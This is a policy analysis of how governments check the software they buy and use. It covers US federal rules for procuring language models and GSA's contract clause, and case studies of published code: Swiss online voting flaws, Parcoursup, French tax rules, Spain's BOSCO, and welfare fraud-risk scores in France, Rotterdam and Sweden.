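### The executive order and the OMB memo

US federal policy has followed this third approach for language models since July 2025, when President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order directs agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

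The order lets vendors disclose their ideological judgments through the system prompt, specifications, test results or other documents, even though whether a developer did something intentionally is a question about how it built the model. It also directs OMB to avoid requiring disclosure of weights and other sensitive technical data "where practicable".

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued that December, repeated the qualification. An agency could therefore still ask for weights if it had no other way to judge a model. Besides the usage policy and the cards, every agency must request user guides and a way to report outputs that break the principles. If the planned use calls for it, the agency can also ask for:

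- system prompts that guide how the model responds, and the kinds of output its filters block
- the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests
- any training that took place outside the United States
- changes made to satisfy a foreign regulator
- changes made by a vendor that did not develop the model, such as extra filters or fine-tuning.

Some of this would help in investigating a bad answer. A reseller's extra instructions might explain why a chatbot misleads applicants when the original model does not. But OMB advised agencies to limit these additional requests to matters directly relevant to truthfulness and neutrality. The lists do not include outcome data, so an agency could meet every requirement without learning how often a benefits assistant states the wrong amount. The memo also lets agencies decide whether to apply its requirements to AI models other than language models,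 so the requirements might not cover a risk score based on logistic regression.

Vendors face consequences if they refuse to correct a problem. In a memo, OMB told agencies to make the relevant requirements "material" to eligibility and payment, which helps an agency end the contract. Under the executive order, the vendor then pays to shut the system down. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

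### How GSA's contract clause changed

GSA turned these policies into contract terms over the following year. It published a draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March and revised it in June after industry objected. The final version took effect on October 19 as a "class deviation", which lets GSA use the clause before it completes formal rulemaking. The table takes the March terms from the draft itself, the June terms from descriptions by ACT, the Business Software Alliance and Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), and the final terms from Will.

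| Term | March draft | June redraft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideology | Model must be truthful and neutral | No deliberate partisan judgments, including through the choice of training data | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Foreign components | Banned | Allowed, with limits on foreign control | Contractors need not pass the limits down to fully open models or other open-source components |
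| Government may suspend use | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
| Supplier's share of shutdown costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, if it broke the ideology rule | Capped | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

GSA kept the government's right to test throughout the drafting. The March draft let the government run automated tests at any time, using its own questions, on the system as configured for government users, and required the contractor to supply the tools. An agency with this right could run the same questions every night and notice when a supplier had changed the model without saying so. The final clause still allows automated assessments of bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors that the government chooses. It also overrides conflicting terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of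 AI Contract Clause*, so a supplier can't use its standard terms to forbid the tests.

Suppliers asked to know what the tests would contain. Under the March draft, the government had no duty to reveal its questions or methods. The June redraft required it to do so only if it used the results as the basis for ending a contract, and ACT considered that too late. ACT accepted that a company could build a model to pass a test it had seen in advance, so it asked only for a general description of the tests, fixed when the parties sign the contract. The Business Software Alliance preferred widely available test methods. ACT's proposal seems better for the buyer, because a developer may have trained its model on a public test's questions.

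A general description helps only if people agree on what counts as a right answer. The regulation defines the right answer for a benefit payment, but no comparable text defines "unsolicited ideological content", which the government may also test for. Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, said the phrase could mean very different things to different people (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, said GSA's cuts to the neutrality language reflected how unworkable the requirement was. Contractors must still provide their documents and test methods on neutrality when the government asks.

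The contractor must also report a material change within seven calendar days if it materially increases bias, weakens safeguards, or makes the model less accurate or otherwise worse. In the March draft, the seven days ran from when the contractor identified the change. If an update made a chatbot more likely to discourage disabled applicants, the contractor might not notice for months and could then take another week to tell the agency, which would be using the altered model all that time. The contractor is also the first to judge whether a change is material.

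A broader duty to report changes would produce too many notices. ACT pointed out that the June redraft defined a material change as any modification that "could affect" the system's trustworthiness, security or integrity. Suppliers make hundreds of small changes, and an agency that received a notice about each one would soon stop reading them. The March draft's safeguard was more useful. It required reasonable efforts to give agencies 30 days with the old and new models side by side before a major replacement, so an agency could have put the same questions to both and compared the answers.

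The clause gives inspectable models an advantage only through its foreign-control exception for fully open models. GSA may have left open-weight models out of the exception because outsiders can't examine their training data and code for signs of foreign influence.

The difference may affect open-weight developers less than the wording suggests. PSC (2026), a trade association of federal contractors, said passing duties down to them was unworkable. Many post their weights online and never deal with the company that uses them. GSA's final clause passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data, so a developer who only posts weights would probably have no duties under it. The main contractor would still have to satisfy the clause for the model it supplies.

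### Which faults would documents and tests catch?

Documents are good at revealing problems the supplier already knows about. If a model card lists poor performance in Spanish, an office with many Spanish-speaking applicants can choose another model without running any tests. Tests are better at finding frequent errors, outdated settings and unannounced changes.

A good tester would probably also find the fault that underpays families with two children. Testers commonly try values on both sides of each limit in a rule, which here means households with one, two and three children. Real benefit law is harder to test. If a payment depends on 20 yes-or-no conditions, there are more than a million possible combinations. A computer can run them all in minutes, but someone has to know the right answer for each. The practical way to get a million right answers is to write a second benefit program,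 and reading the first one may take less work.

For the lone-parent risk score, a buyer who relies on tests should insist on getting the probability as well as the decision whether to check someone. Sharing the probability reveals no code. The buyer would still need outcome data to learn whether the score is accurate for lone parents, and the office can't collect those data until it has checked real people.

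Language models can have faults that are too rare for a short test to catch reliably. A test of 1,000 questions has about a 90% chance of missing a fault that appears once in 10,000 answers, but an office that sends 10,000 letters a month should expect that fault about once a month. Complaints and outcome data may reveal it, but only after someone has received the wrong letter.

Documents also often fail to show where a model came from. The Business Software Alliance said that developers routinely fine-tune other people's models or use them to train smaller ones, and that traces of the original model remain in the weights but are often missing from the documentation. The group was arguing that GSA should drop its limits on foreign components because contractors couldn't comply with them. But if it is right, a buyer who sees only the documents may not know whose model it is buying, even though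 the weights contain evidence of this.

### Who checks that the documents are true?

Many agencies buy language models through a reseller or as part of a larger product. OMB acknowledged that what these agencies can learn depends on whether the developer is willing to cooperate. Under the final clause, contractors demonstrate compliance partly through their subcontractors' attestations and records of their own checks, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. An agency may therefore be relying on a reseller's account of what the developer said. The reseller may be unable to provide anything better, since ACT says contractors can't audit the training decisions behind someone else's open-weight model.

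If a card gives a score on a public test, agency staff can check it by running the test again. They can't check a statement that the developer removed personal records from the training data, because that would require the data. Neither OMB's memo nor GSA's March draft requires an independent body to verify such statements.

Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly lies about something material to a federal payment can owe three times the government's losses, and employees who report the lie can share in the money. That threat is a serious deterrent to inventing a test result, but a much weaker one to making a vague statement such as "we took steps to reduce bias", which is hard to prove false.

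The public can check even less. GSA's March draft barred the government from disclosing a contractor's confidential documents unless the law required it, and the June redraft let contractors leave trade secrets out of the documents, according to Crowell & Moring. A Canadian applicant can at least read a summary of a peer review. Agencies could publish the results of their own tests, which would offer something similar without revealing a supplier's secrets. The March draft gave the government ownership of its test questions and methods, and did not stop an agency from publishing them once it had finished using them.

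## What outsiders found in published government code

A buyer who relies on documents and tests can miss faults that the supplier didn't write down and the tester didn't think to check for. Outsiders may catch them if they can read the code and choose to look. Skilled people examined published code in three European cases. They found serious flaws in Swiss online voting software, but learned much less from the code that France had published for university admissions and income tax, because important parts were missing.

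### The flaw in Swiss online voting

Swiss Post, the state-owned postal company, supplies an online voting system to the cantons, the regional governments that run Swiss elections. From 2016, four cantons used version 1.0 of its sVote software, which came from the Spanish company Scytl and was certified for up to half of voters. In 2018, Swiss Post proposed version 2.1 for all voters. To be certified for all voters, the system had to produce evidence that let auditors check the result even if insiders had tampered with all but one of the servers in a group. Federal rules also required the source code to be available online for free, and allowed anyone to run it and publish studies of it.

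Swiss Post released the code for its online voting system in February 2019. On March 12, *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 2019) reported that someone who controlled part of the system could change votes and still produce a mathematical proof that nothing had changed. Thomas Haines of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology and Rolf Haenni of the Bern University of Applied Sciences had each found the same flaw independently.

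The flaw was in the step that keeps votes secret. Before the count, several servers in turn shuffle and re-encrypt the votes so that nobody can match a vote to a voter. A dishonest operator could use this step to replace votes, so each server has to prove that the votes coming out are the ones that went in, without revealing how it reordered them. The server first publishes a commitment, the technique that Kroll and his co-authors proposed for secret programs, and then answers questions about what it has committed to.

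In a simplified version with one value, the server commits to a number *a* by choosing a random number *r* and publishing H^r × G^a, where H and G are fixed numbers. The commitment holds the server to its choice only if nobody knows which power of H equals G. Suppose an operator knows that G = H^5, and commits to the number 2 with *r* = 10. The operator can later pretend to have committed to 3 with *r* = 5, because both give the same published value:

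```
H^10 * G^2  =  H^10 * H^10  =  H^20
H^5  * G^3  =  H^5  * H^15  =  H^20
```

The numbers used in practice have hundreds of digits, so nobody could find the secret power by trial and error. But in sVote each server generated H and G itself, by raising a known number to random powers. Anyone who kept those powers could work out the secret. Security depended on the server deleting them, which auditors had no way to check.

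Lewis and colleagues posted a worked example in which prime numbers stand for the candidates. Votes for candidates 2, 2, 3 and 7 went into the shuffle, and votes for 2, 3, 3 and 7 came out. One vote had moved from candidate 2 to candidate 3, which put 3 ahead, but the proof still passed the check.

To exploit the flaw, an attacker needed control of a shuffling server and, in one version of the attack, secret values from voters' computers as well. The researchers found no sign that anyone had planted the flaw. The fix was to generate H and G by a public procedure, so that auditors could confirm that nobody had chosen them to fit a secret.

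Scytl already had a formal proof that the system was secure. Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to think the proof contained an error, but it depended on the shuffle being sound, and the shuffle in the actual code was not. An official who relied only on the system's documents could therefore have bought a faulty program even if the proof was valid.

### The second flaw and the suspension

Later in March the same researchers reported another flaw, in how the system generated questions for its proofs. To prove that the votes were decrypted correctly, an operator must answer a question they could not have predicted. Nobody is there to ask it, so the software calculates the question from the operator's claim, and any change to the claim should also change the question. sVote left part of the claim out of this calculation, so a cheating operator could get the question first and then choose a false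 claim that fitted the answer.

An attacker could use this flaw to make valid votes invalid without the proof failing, according to Swissinfo's *Additional flaw found in Swiss Post e-voting system*. Swiss Post replied that officials would have noticed during the count, because the system does not allow invalid votes to be counted. That is a fair point about this attack, but officials would have had to notice the problem themselves, because the proof would have shown that everything was in order.

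In *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (2019), the Swiss Federal Chancellery announced the first flaw and said that the system already in use was unaffected. But Haines, Lewis and colleagues later reported, in *How not to prove your election outcome*, that version 1.0, which cantons had used in binding votes, shared one of the weaknesses they had found by then. Another weakness was present in a system that the Australian state of New South Wales had used for an election. They did not report that anyone had exploited either weakness.

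The Chancellery confirmed that Swiss Post had not met the legal requirements, and began reviewing how it certified and approved voting systems. No canton used sVote in the May 2019 referendum or the October federal elections. Swiss Post withdrew it in July, a month after Geneva withdrew its own system, leaving Switzerland with no online voting.

### Did it take publication to find the flaws?

While the cryptographers were reading the code, about 3,200 people were attacking a running copy of the system in a public test. They submitted 173 findings, according to Swiss Post's *Publications and source code*. The authorities and Swiss Post confirmed 16, all in the lowest category. That count evidently excludes the cryptographers' discoveries. Behavioural testing is poorly suited to finding a fault that only an insider can exploit. The system gave correct results whenever its operators were honest,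 so the attackers could have kept trying for months without noticing the flaw in the shuffle.

Confidential inspection might have worked, and the official terms of access were close to it. Researchers who enrolled had to accept a non-disclosure agreement that barred them from publishing a vulnerability until 45 days after their last communication with the owners about it, so each new message could restart the 45-day wait. If a researcher had signed and last written to Swiss Post on March 12, they could have published on April 26 at the earliest, about three weeks before the May vote.

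Lewis and colleagues never enrolled for official access. They downloaded an unofficial copy, asked researchers with official access to confirm it was genuine, and agreed with the Chancellery and Swiss Post on the timing of their announcement. The episode is therefore evidence for open access with few conditions, rather than for the conditions Swiss Post had set.

Three independent discoveries within weeks suggest that the flaw was fairly easy for the right specialist to see, and that earlier reviewers either lacked that specialty or didn't check this step. A department could have hired any of these cryptographers as a confidential reviewer, but it would have had to know whom to ask, whereas any specialist can choose to examine published code.

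### Permanent publication since 2021

Swiss Post published a redesigned voting system in stages during 2021 and opened a permanent bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Rewards range from €100 to €230,000, with the largest sums for ways to change votes without voters or auditors noticing. Swiss Post lets anyone compile the code and simulate an election on their own computer. It promises not to take legal action against people who follow the rules, and it publishes every finding it accepts.

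| Stage | Reports | Accepted | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation-only stage | 39 | 9 | €49,450 |
| July to September 2025 | 103 | 5, with 14 still under review | €4,500 |
| Public attack test, July 2026 | 85 | 6 | about CHF 38,000 |

Swiss Post said the programme had received 344 reports by June 2024, including five findings of high severity and none that were critical. *Ensuring greater security*, a post by a Swiss Post spokesman (Dauner, 2026), puts total payments at about €246,000 by July 6, 2026. That is roughly €50,000 a year, less than the cost of employing one Swiss programmer, though it excludes the staff who sort the reports. The public attack test that began the same day added the 38,000 francs in the table. One of its six findings was of high severity. It might have stopped people from reaching the voting server, but it did not put their votes at risk (Dauner, 2026, *Hacker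 test passed*).

The lack of critical findings is reassuring because capable people had a good reason to look for them, but it doesn't rule out every serious problem. Swiss Post makes the final decision on severity, and the bounty excludes attacks that involve infiltrating the office that prints voters' code sheets. Bryan Ford, a computer scientist who audited the system for the government, listed its dependence on a single trusted printing authority among the known issues that worried him.

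Some accepted findings were important. In 2021 the security researcher Ruben Santamarta noticed that a digital signature did not cover one of the encryption keys it should have protected. In theory an attacker could have added their own voting cards and cast votes with them, according to Swiss Post's *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 31 December 2021* (2021). Swiss Post rated the flaw as medium and fixed it. Cantons did not start using the new system until 2023, so no real election was at risk.

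Since July 2021, the government has also paid experts to examine the system. Ford (2022), in *Auditing the Swiss Post E-voting System*, found no critical vulnerability and called the programme's openness unprecedented, but listed gaps in the documentation and in the safeguards for the auditors' independence. In 2026 the security firm Orange Cyberdefense, working for the Chancellery with full access to the source code, found a type of flaw that can let an attacker run their own commands on a computer. Bounty hunters could have examined the code too. The flaw may have been new, since Swiss Post updates the software often, but the Chancellery would have been unwise to rely on volunteers alone.

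### Parcoursup and the missing 99%

In 2018 France replaced a university admissions platform that had used a lottery as a last resort. The new platform, Parcoursup, had to serve about 700,000 school-leavers that year, and the government promised complete transparency about how the platform allocated places. On May 21 the ministry of higher education published the code that matches candidates to places.

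France's Court of Auditors, the Cour des comptes, then examined the platform at the request of the National Assembly. *Un premier bilan de l’accès à l’enseignement supérieur* (2020) explains that the court hired an outside contractor to help audit the code. The auditors looked at about a hundred times as much code as the ministry had released, and concluded that 99% of the platform's source code was still closed. They considered the published part of limited use for understanding or evaluating how candidates got their places.

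The auditors found 1,582 critical violations, or flaws that programmers should correct quickly, according to extracts from their report quoted in *Audit du code source de Parcoursup par la Cour des comptes* (Fermigier, 2020). Unusually complex components made up 27% of the code, while professional standards recommend at most 5 to 7%. The ministry attributed this to the complexity of French education, but the auditors thought the programmers should restructure the code. A separate security audit, which the ministry had commissioned in July 2018, had already rated the risk "very high". That may help explain why the administration cited security flaws when it fought a request for the code in court.

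The published code had a higher density of critical violations than the closed code, which counts against the argument that programmers take more care when they know others will read their work. The ministry objected that the audit's measures did not suit code written so informally, but this does little to defend the code's quality. The comparison is still weak evidence about open code in general, because the published portion was small and the ministry had built the platform in a hurry.

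Most rejected candidates could not have learned why they were rejected even from the full code, because the matching program starts from lists in which each course has already ranked its applicants. If a course with 100 places ranks someone 2,000th, that person has little chance of getting in even if the program works perfectly. The courses ranked applicants with about 15,000 formulas of their own, known as local algorithms, which stayed secret.

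The auditors worked out much of what the formulas did without seeing them. They were the only outside body with the platform's complete data, and they trained machine-learning models on it to identify the criteria behind each course's ranking of candidates. These included marks, location, the type of baccalaureate (the French school-leaving qualification) and the candidate's school. Such models show what predicts a rank, which can differ from what the course considers. For example, a school may appear to matter because its pupils tend to have better marks in a subject the model leaves out. Still, the auditors got an overview of thousands of courses without asking each one for its formula.

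The most informative findings about Parcoursup came from an official body that had privileged access and published its conclusions. This supports confidential inspection more than publication, at least when a government decides for itself how much to publish. But the inspectors could not make anyone act on their conclusions. The Court had called for the ranking formulas to be made public, and five years later the opposition politician Alexis Corbière said in *Parcoursup*, a written question to the minister, that the call had had no effect (Corbière, 2025).

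### The French income tax program

The French tax office published much more of its income tax program than the ministry did of Parcoursup, but outsiders still could not use it to reproduce a tax bill. When three computer scientists, Denis Merigoux, Raphaël Monat and Jonathan Protzenko, tried to do so, they first had to build software to run the rules, which the tax office writes in its own programming language. They then found that the published rules alone did not give the right answers, because the office had withheld the part of the program that controls how many times to apply the rules and with what inputs.

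Suppose the law says that tax breaks may save a household no more than 10,000 euros. To apply that limit, a program has to calculate the household's tax twice, with and without the breaks, and compare the two amounts. Someone who had only the rules for a single calculation could read every line correctly and still get the wrong bill.

The researchers obtained what they needed by working with the tax office. The office also let them use its private test cases, which pair a tax return with the correct result, so they could confirm that their version produced the right amounts. The office had something to gain from helping, because its existing software for running the rules dated from around 1990 and had become hard to maintain. It made plans to switch to the researchers' replacement.

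Publication probably helped start this collaboration, since the researchers could study most of the rules before they approached anyone. But a claimant's lawyer could not have counted on the same help, and would have been left with a program that gave the wrong answer.

### What made publication useful

To check a decision, outsiders need everything that affects it, so the share of code that a government publishes is a poor guide to the value of the release. The tax office left out much less than the ministry did, but enough to make the results wrong. For Parcoursup, outsiders also needed ranking formulas that were not part of the central program.

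Outsiders also need to be able to run the code. Anyone with a working copy of sVote could confirm that the false proof passed, so Swiss Post and the government could hardly dispute it. Test cases are just as important, because without them an outsider who gets a strange result can't tell whether the program is wrong or their copy of it is. Agencies can easily publish test cases by inventing the households. The benefit program described earlier would have been easy to correct if the office had published the right payment for a family with two children along with the code.

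Running a program at home still doesn't prove that the government uses the same one. Swiss Post has adopted reproducible builds, which means that anyone who compiles the published code should get exactly the same program file. In the audit, Ford asked whether independent parties repeat the process and whether the servers run the resulting file. Most departments that publish code offer no such check.

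Finding suitable readers is harder. Election cryptography is an established academic field, and its researchers can build a career on breaking a national voting system. Haines and colleagues argued that if the law does not support open analysis, only people who would secretly exploit flaws have an incentive to look for them. A department that publishes a program for calculating housing benefit can't expect the same attention from academics. It needs readers who understand both benefit law and code, and it may have to pay some of them.

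Someone also has to respond to what the readers find. Swiss rules require a permanent bug bounty, and in 2019 the government could bar a faulty system from use. Responding takes work, partly because many reports are invalid. Between July and September 2025, Swiss Post rejected 84 of 103 reports because it could not reproduce them or they did not identify a vulnerability, according to its *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 30 September 2025* (2025). A small agency might reasonably worry about that burden, though it would probably receive far fewer reports if it offered no prizes.

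All three cases are known because somebody examined the code and wrote about it. Published programs that nobody reads usually lead to no paper or news story, so a collection of famous cases makes publication seem more productive than it is. Secret code creates the opposite bias, because its undiscovered flaws also go unrecorded. Haines and colleagues pointed out that many other countries buy voting software from the same supplier without publishing it, and did not know whether any of those countries had the same weaknesses. Researchers could get a fairer estimate by randomly sampling published government programs and counting how many had ever been corrected because of an outsider's report. The figures for US federal code on GitHub come closest, but they count comments and proposed changes, not errors that agencies fixed.

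## Benefit systems: what the code revealed and what other evidence revealed

The people who examined Swiss Post's code were looking for programming mistakes, but people who investigate benefit systems often want to know whether a system wrongly refuses claimants or sends inspectors to some groups more than others. A system can treat a group badly even when its code does what the programmers intended. In four European cases, outsiders investigated such questions using different combinations of documents, code, weights and outcome data.

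### BOSCO's errors came out before its code

Spanish electricity retailers use the BOSCO software to check whether an applicant is a vulnerable consumer and so entitled to a discount. Civio asked for the source code in 2018, but the ministry did not reply. In February 2019, Spain's transparency council decided that Civio should get the technical specification, the test results and any other documents explaining how BOSCO worked, but not the code. This history comes from the Supreme Court judgment that settled the case, *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (Tribunal Supremo, 2025).

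The documents that Civio received include a functional analysis, which describes what the program is supposed to do, and a set of use cases. A lawyer who can't program can compare such documents with the regulation. The documents wouldn't reveal a mistake that a programmer made later, such as the one that underpaid families with two children in the earlier example. But even without the code, Civio reported in 2019 that significant errors in BOSCO kept eligible people from getting the discount.

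It is hard to say how many people the errors affected. According to Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019), 1.1 million of the 5.5 million people who might have qualified had the discount, and the previous government had expected 2.5 million to have it. Civio blamed the complicated application process and the lack of explanations for refusals, as well as the software. To separate these causes, someone would have had to recheck a sample of refused applications, because reading the code would not have been enough.

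### How the Spanish courts treated secrecy

Two lower courts refused to order the code's release. The National Court held in April 2024 that the state, like a company, can own intellectual property in its software. It also relied on a report by a government IT official, who warned that an attacker could find an unknown flaw in the code and use it to reach tax and social security databases. BOSCO handles sensitive information, such as whether an applicant has a disability or is a victim of gender violence.

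Some of the report's warnings were less convincing. Civio pointed out in *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) that the official also feared phishing in the ministry's name, although anyone can copy the ministry's logo from its website. Civio added that the code should not contain database passwords anyway.

The National Court also accepted the argument that BOSCO is only a tool. Each refusal is still an administrative act, so a claimant can challenge it without seeing the code. That works reasonably well for a single mistake but badly when a program makes the same mistake thousands of times, because each claimant sees only their own refusal and may assume it was correct.

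The Supreme Court gave this problem a lot of weight when it reversed the decision in September 2025. According to Civio, the court noted that BOSCO decides automatically without giving reasons, and that an error in it has a "multiplier effect". The judges also observed that Spain had no independent authority to check that such programs work properly. An advocate of confidential inspection could point out that the case for giving Civio the code would have been weaker if a competent inspector had already examined it.

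On intellectual property, the court found that the government had claimed a "mere risk of potential harm" without explaining what the harm would be. It said the protection is weaker when the administration owns a program that serves the public and has no market value to exploit. This reasoning is less helpful to someone who wants a commercial product's code, because a company that sells the same fraud detector to 20 governments could describe the sales it would lose.

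The court accepted that releasing code can create security risks, but said that developers can generally foresee them and design the software accordingly. If the mere possibility of an attack justified withholding code, nobody could ever obtain the code of any public program. The court also thought outside scrutiny might improve security, though it called this benefit as hypothetical as the risk. Judges must therefore weigh each system's particular risks, and a government with specific evidence of danger could still win.

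As a fallback, Civio had asked the court for only the part of the code that makes the decision, so that it could check the conditions against the law. That would have left out the code that connects to databases, which is of more interest to an attacker than to a claimant's lawyer. The court ordered the release of all the source code, but the narrower request could be a useful compromise for a system with more serious security risks.

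Civio won the case, but at the end of 2025, seven years into the dispute, the government still had not handed over the code. Civio made enforcing the judgment one of its aims for 2026. The case had set an important precedent, but everything Civio had learned about BOSCO's errors had come from other evidence.

### What the French code showed

In France, the campaign group La Quadrature du Net sought the code for the risk score used by Cnaf, the family benefits fund, and at first got only out-of-date code. In December 2022 Cada, the commission on access to documents, accepted that Cnaf could withhold the current version because the score can uncover fraud. In 2023 Cnaf released parts of the 2010 and 2014 versions.

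Cnaf's score is a logistic regression, like the lone-parent example, so the campaigners could list each variable with its odds ratio, the number by which it multiplies the odds. The old versions included some surprising variables, such as how many days a claimant had logged in to the website over 18 months and how many emails they had sent. *Mémoire en réplique*, a legal brief for the campaigners by the lawyer Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, argued that such variables might be correlated with overpayments but had no proper scientific basis.

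Cnaf had been using a newer version since late 2019. When 15 organisations challenged the score before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024, they did not know that version's odds ratios. On January 15, 2026, Cnaf published the code of the version that replaced it, which came into use that month. The organisations then asked for the version they had sued over, and were still waiting two days later when they filed their next brief.

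The new score estimates the chance that a household has been overpaid by at least €600 over at least six months. Caf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), the note explaining the code, gives the odds ratios and the results of checks on a random sample of households. The table shows some of these figures for the part of the score that covers the period before the state began filling in claimants' income declarations automatically.

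| Household's situation | Multiplies the odds by | Share of such households with a large, long overpayment |
|---|---:|---:|
| More than €250 a month of the in-work benefit *prime d'activité* | 2.7 | 42% |
| Child over 19 at home | 1.5 | 32% |
| Partner not working | 1.3 | 29% |
| Income at least twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 4% |
| Professional guardian manages the case | 0.3 | 6% |

Anyone can multiply these numbers to find that a household in all of the first three situations has about 5.3 times the odds (2.7 × 1.5 × 1.3) of an otherwise identical household in none of them. The note also explains why Cnaf thinks each situation matters. For example, a child over 19 is more likely to have a job, and parents may forget to report the income.

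The score goes up for a household with a student child, but the campaigners learned only from the code that the child must be over 16, as Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh reported in *Mémoire en observations*. A family with a child of 15 could not have worked out its score correctly from the note alone.

Publication also let outsiders see what Cnaf had removed. The new version has no variables for website visits, emails, sex, nationality or address. Cnaf says it kept a sensitive characteristic only if a benefit rule could explain its link with overpayments. The campaigners' objections to the old code may have influenced these choices, but Cnaf had other reasons to rebuild the score. It had developed the previous version from data that ended in March 2017, before major changes to in-work and housing benefits.

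The weights probably do not reflect past inspectors' suspicions about whom to check, because Cnaf fitted them to 12,000 households it had chosen at random and checked. An outsider could not have learned this from the weights, which do not show how the sample was chosen.

### What the French statistics added

In October 2025, Cnaf showed its ethics committee a study of which households received high scores. According to Cnaf's *Séance du comité d’éthique sur les usages des données, des algorithmes* (2025), the committee included representatives of Changer de Cap and the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, two organisations that were suing the fund. The campaigners gave the study to the court in December, a month before Cnaf published the code.

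The study compared all claimants with the households that the old score had led inspectors to check in 2024. These are some of the figures that Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh quoted:

| Group | Share of all claimant households | Share of score-driven checks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single parents | 16% | 49% |
| Recipients of the minimum income benefit, RSA | 13% | 51% |
| Households with one adult, who is a foreign national | 8% | 23% |

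Nobody could have calculated these shares from the code alone, because they depend on how many households have each combination of characteristics, how far down the list inspectors get and which cases they skip.

The study also examined the new score. Single mothers, people from outside the EU and families receiving an allowance for a disabled child were still over-represented among the highest scores, according to Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh. The new code has no variable for single parenthood, sex, nationality or disability benefits, so other variables evidently raise the scores of many of the same people. For instance, the score goes up for a household that could be receiving child maintenance, and such households often consist of a mother and her children.

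According to the campaigners' brief, Cnaf told the court that the study was not reliable or significant. The campaigners replied that it covered every claimant household in 2024, so an unlucky sample could not explain the results. The campaigners' argument is stronger, particularly since the study counts actual checks as well as scores. But the figures don't show whether the extra checks were unjustified.

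Single parents might be checked more often because they are overpaid more often. According to another document Cnaf gave the committee, their risk of a large, long-lasting overpayment was much higher than average. Cnaf attributes this to the benefits they receive, some of which require frequent and complicated declarations. The campaigners answer that the state wrote the complicated rules, so it cannot use the resulting mistakes to justify checking single parents more.

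Both sides could accept every number and still disagree about whether the additional checks are justified. In October 2025 the Défenseure des droits, France's equality ombudsperson, concluded that Cnaf had not shown that the checks were necessary and appropriate. To show this, Cnaf would need to compare the score with other ways of choosing households to check. It plans to compare it with random selection and with checking the households that receive the most money. Cnaf argues that random selection would put more pressure on households with no income, which have less to declare and so make fewer mistakes.

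The court must also decide how much the score influences inspectors. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and the campaigners argue that calculating a score counts as such a decision when it largely determines who gets checked. Cnaf replies that inspectors choose from a list and also consider other information. By its figures, inspectors checked 28% of households with scores between 0.6 and 0.7 and 63% of those above 0.9 within a year. The score clearly affects who gets checked, though inspectors left more than a third of the top group unchecked.

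However, those figures combine offices with different thresholds. According to the minutes of a later committee meeting, which Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh quoted, inspectors checked nearly all households in the top 1% because the highest scores came first on their lists. A claimant can learn from the published formula how Cnaf calculates the score, but not that a score in the top 1% almost guarantees a check.

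Ten more organisations joined the case in November 2025, bringing the total to 25. La Quadrature du Net (2026) said in January that written arguments would close at the end of the month and that it expected a hearing in the spring. The coalition wants the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, whose ruling would apply across the EU. The coalition welcomed the release of the code but said transparency alone was not enough.

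### Running Rotterdam's model

Until 2021, Rotterdam used a more complicated model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit investigative newsroom, obtained the trained model through freedom of information requests, so its reporters could run it on their own computers. Lighthouse published its findings with the magazine WIRED in March 2023.

The model consisted of 500 decision trees and used 315 pieces of information about each person. A decision tree asks a series of questions and changes the score according to the answers. One invented tree might look like this:

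```
if woman:
    if has_children:
        score = score + 0.3
    else:
        score = score - 0.1
```

In this tree, being a woman raises the score of a parent and lowers the score of someone without children. Unlike a simple logistic regression, the model has no single number for the effect of being a woman. Another tree might score mothers differently depending on their age or how well they speak Dutch. A person could read all 500 trees and still not know whether the model ranks a particular mother above her neighbour.

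The reporters ran the model on invented welfare recipients, changed their characteristics and compared the scores. They found that being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch could all raise a person's score. They could also change several characteristics at once, which matters because two traits that have little effect separately may have a large effect together.

An outsider could run the same test without the file if the city returned a score for every invented person. But the city could then limit how many people the outsider tested, or end the test by switching the system off. The reporters had their own copy, so they could study the model two years after Rotterdam had stopped using it. By then it was too late to spare anyone an investigation, but other cities could still take the findings as a warning about similar models.

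The model file couldn't show whether people with high scores had broken the rules more often. Records of past investigations help answer that only if the city randomly selected some of the people it investigated. Otherwise, the records mostly cover people inspectors already suspected.

### Measuring Sweden's results without the model

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency would not let reporters see the model it used to choose which benefit claims to investigate. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet instead obtained outcome data from the inspectorate that oversees the agency. The data covered people the agency had investigated in 2017, some selected using the model and others at random.

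In November 2024, the reporters published their finding that the model disproportionately selected women, people with foreign backgrounds, people on low incomes and people without a university degree. They had measured this disparity without knowing any of the model's variables or weights.

The random group made the data much more useful. Suppose an agency pays a benefit to 10,000 mothers and 10,000 fathers, and random checks suggest that 5% of each group have been overpaid. A model then selects 900 mothers for investigation, of whom 300 have been overpaid, and 400 fathers, of whom 200 have been overpaid. So 600 of the 9,500 mothers with correct claims (6.3%) are investigated needlessly, compared with 200 of the 9,500 fathers (2.1%). Mothers with correct claims are three times as likely to be investigated, even though mothers and fathers are overpaid equally often.

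The random checks let an outsider show that the model is treating people with correct claims unequally. Without them, the agency could say that mothers make more mistakes, and nobody could prove otherwise. But the outsider still can't tell why the model treats people unequally. It might use the claimant's sex directly, or it might use something more common among mothers, such as part-time work. A programmer would need to know which before trying to fix the problem.

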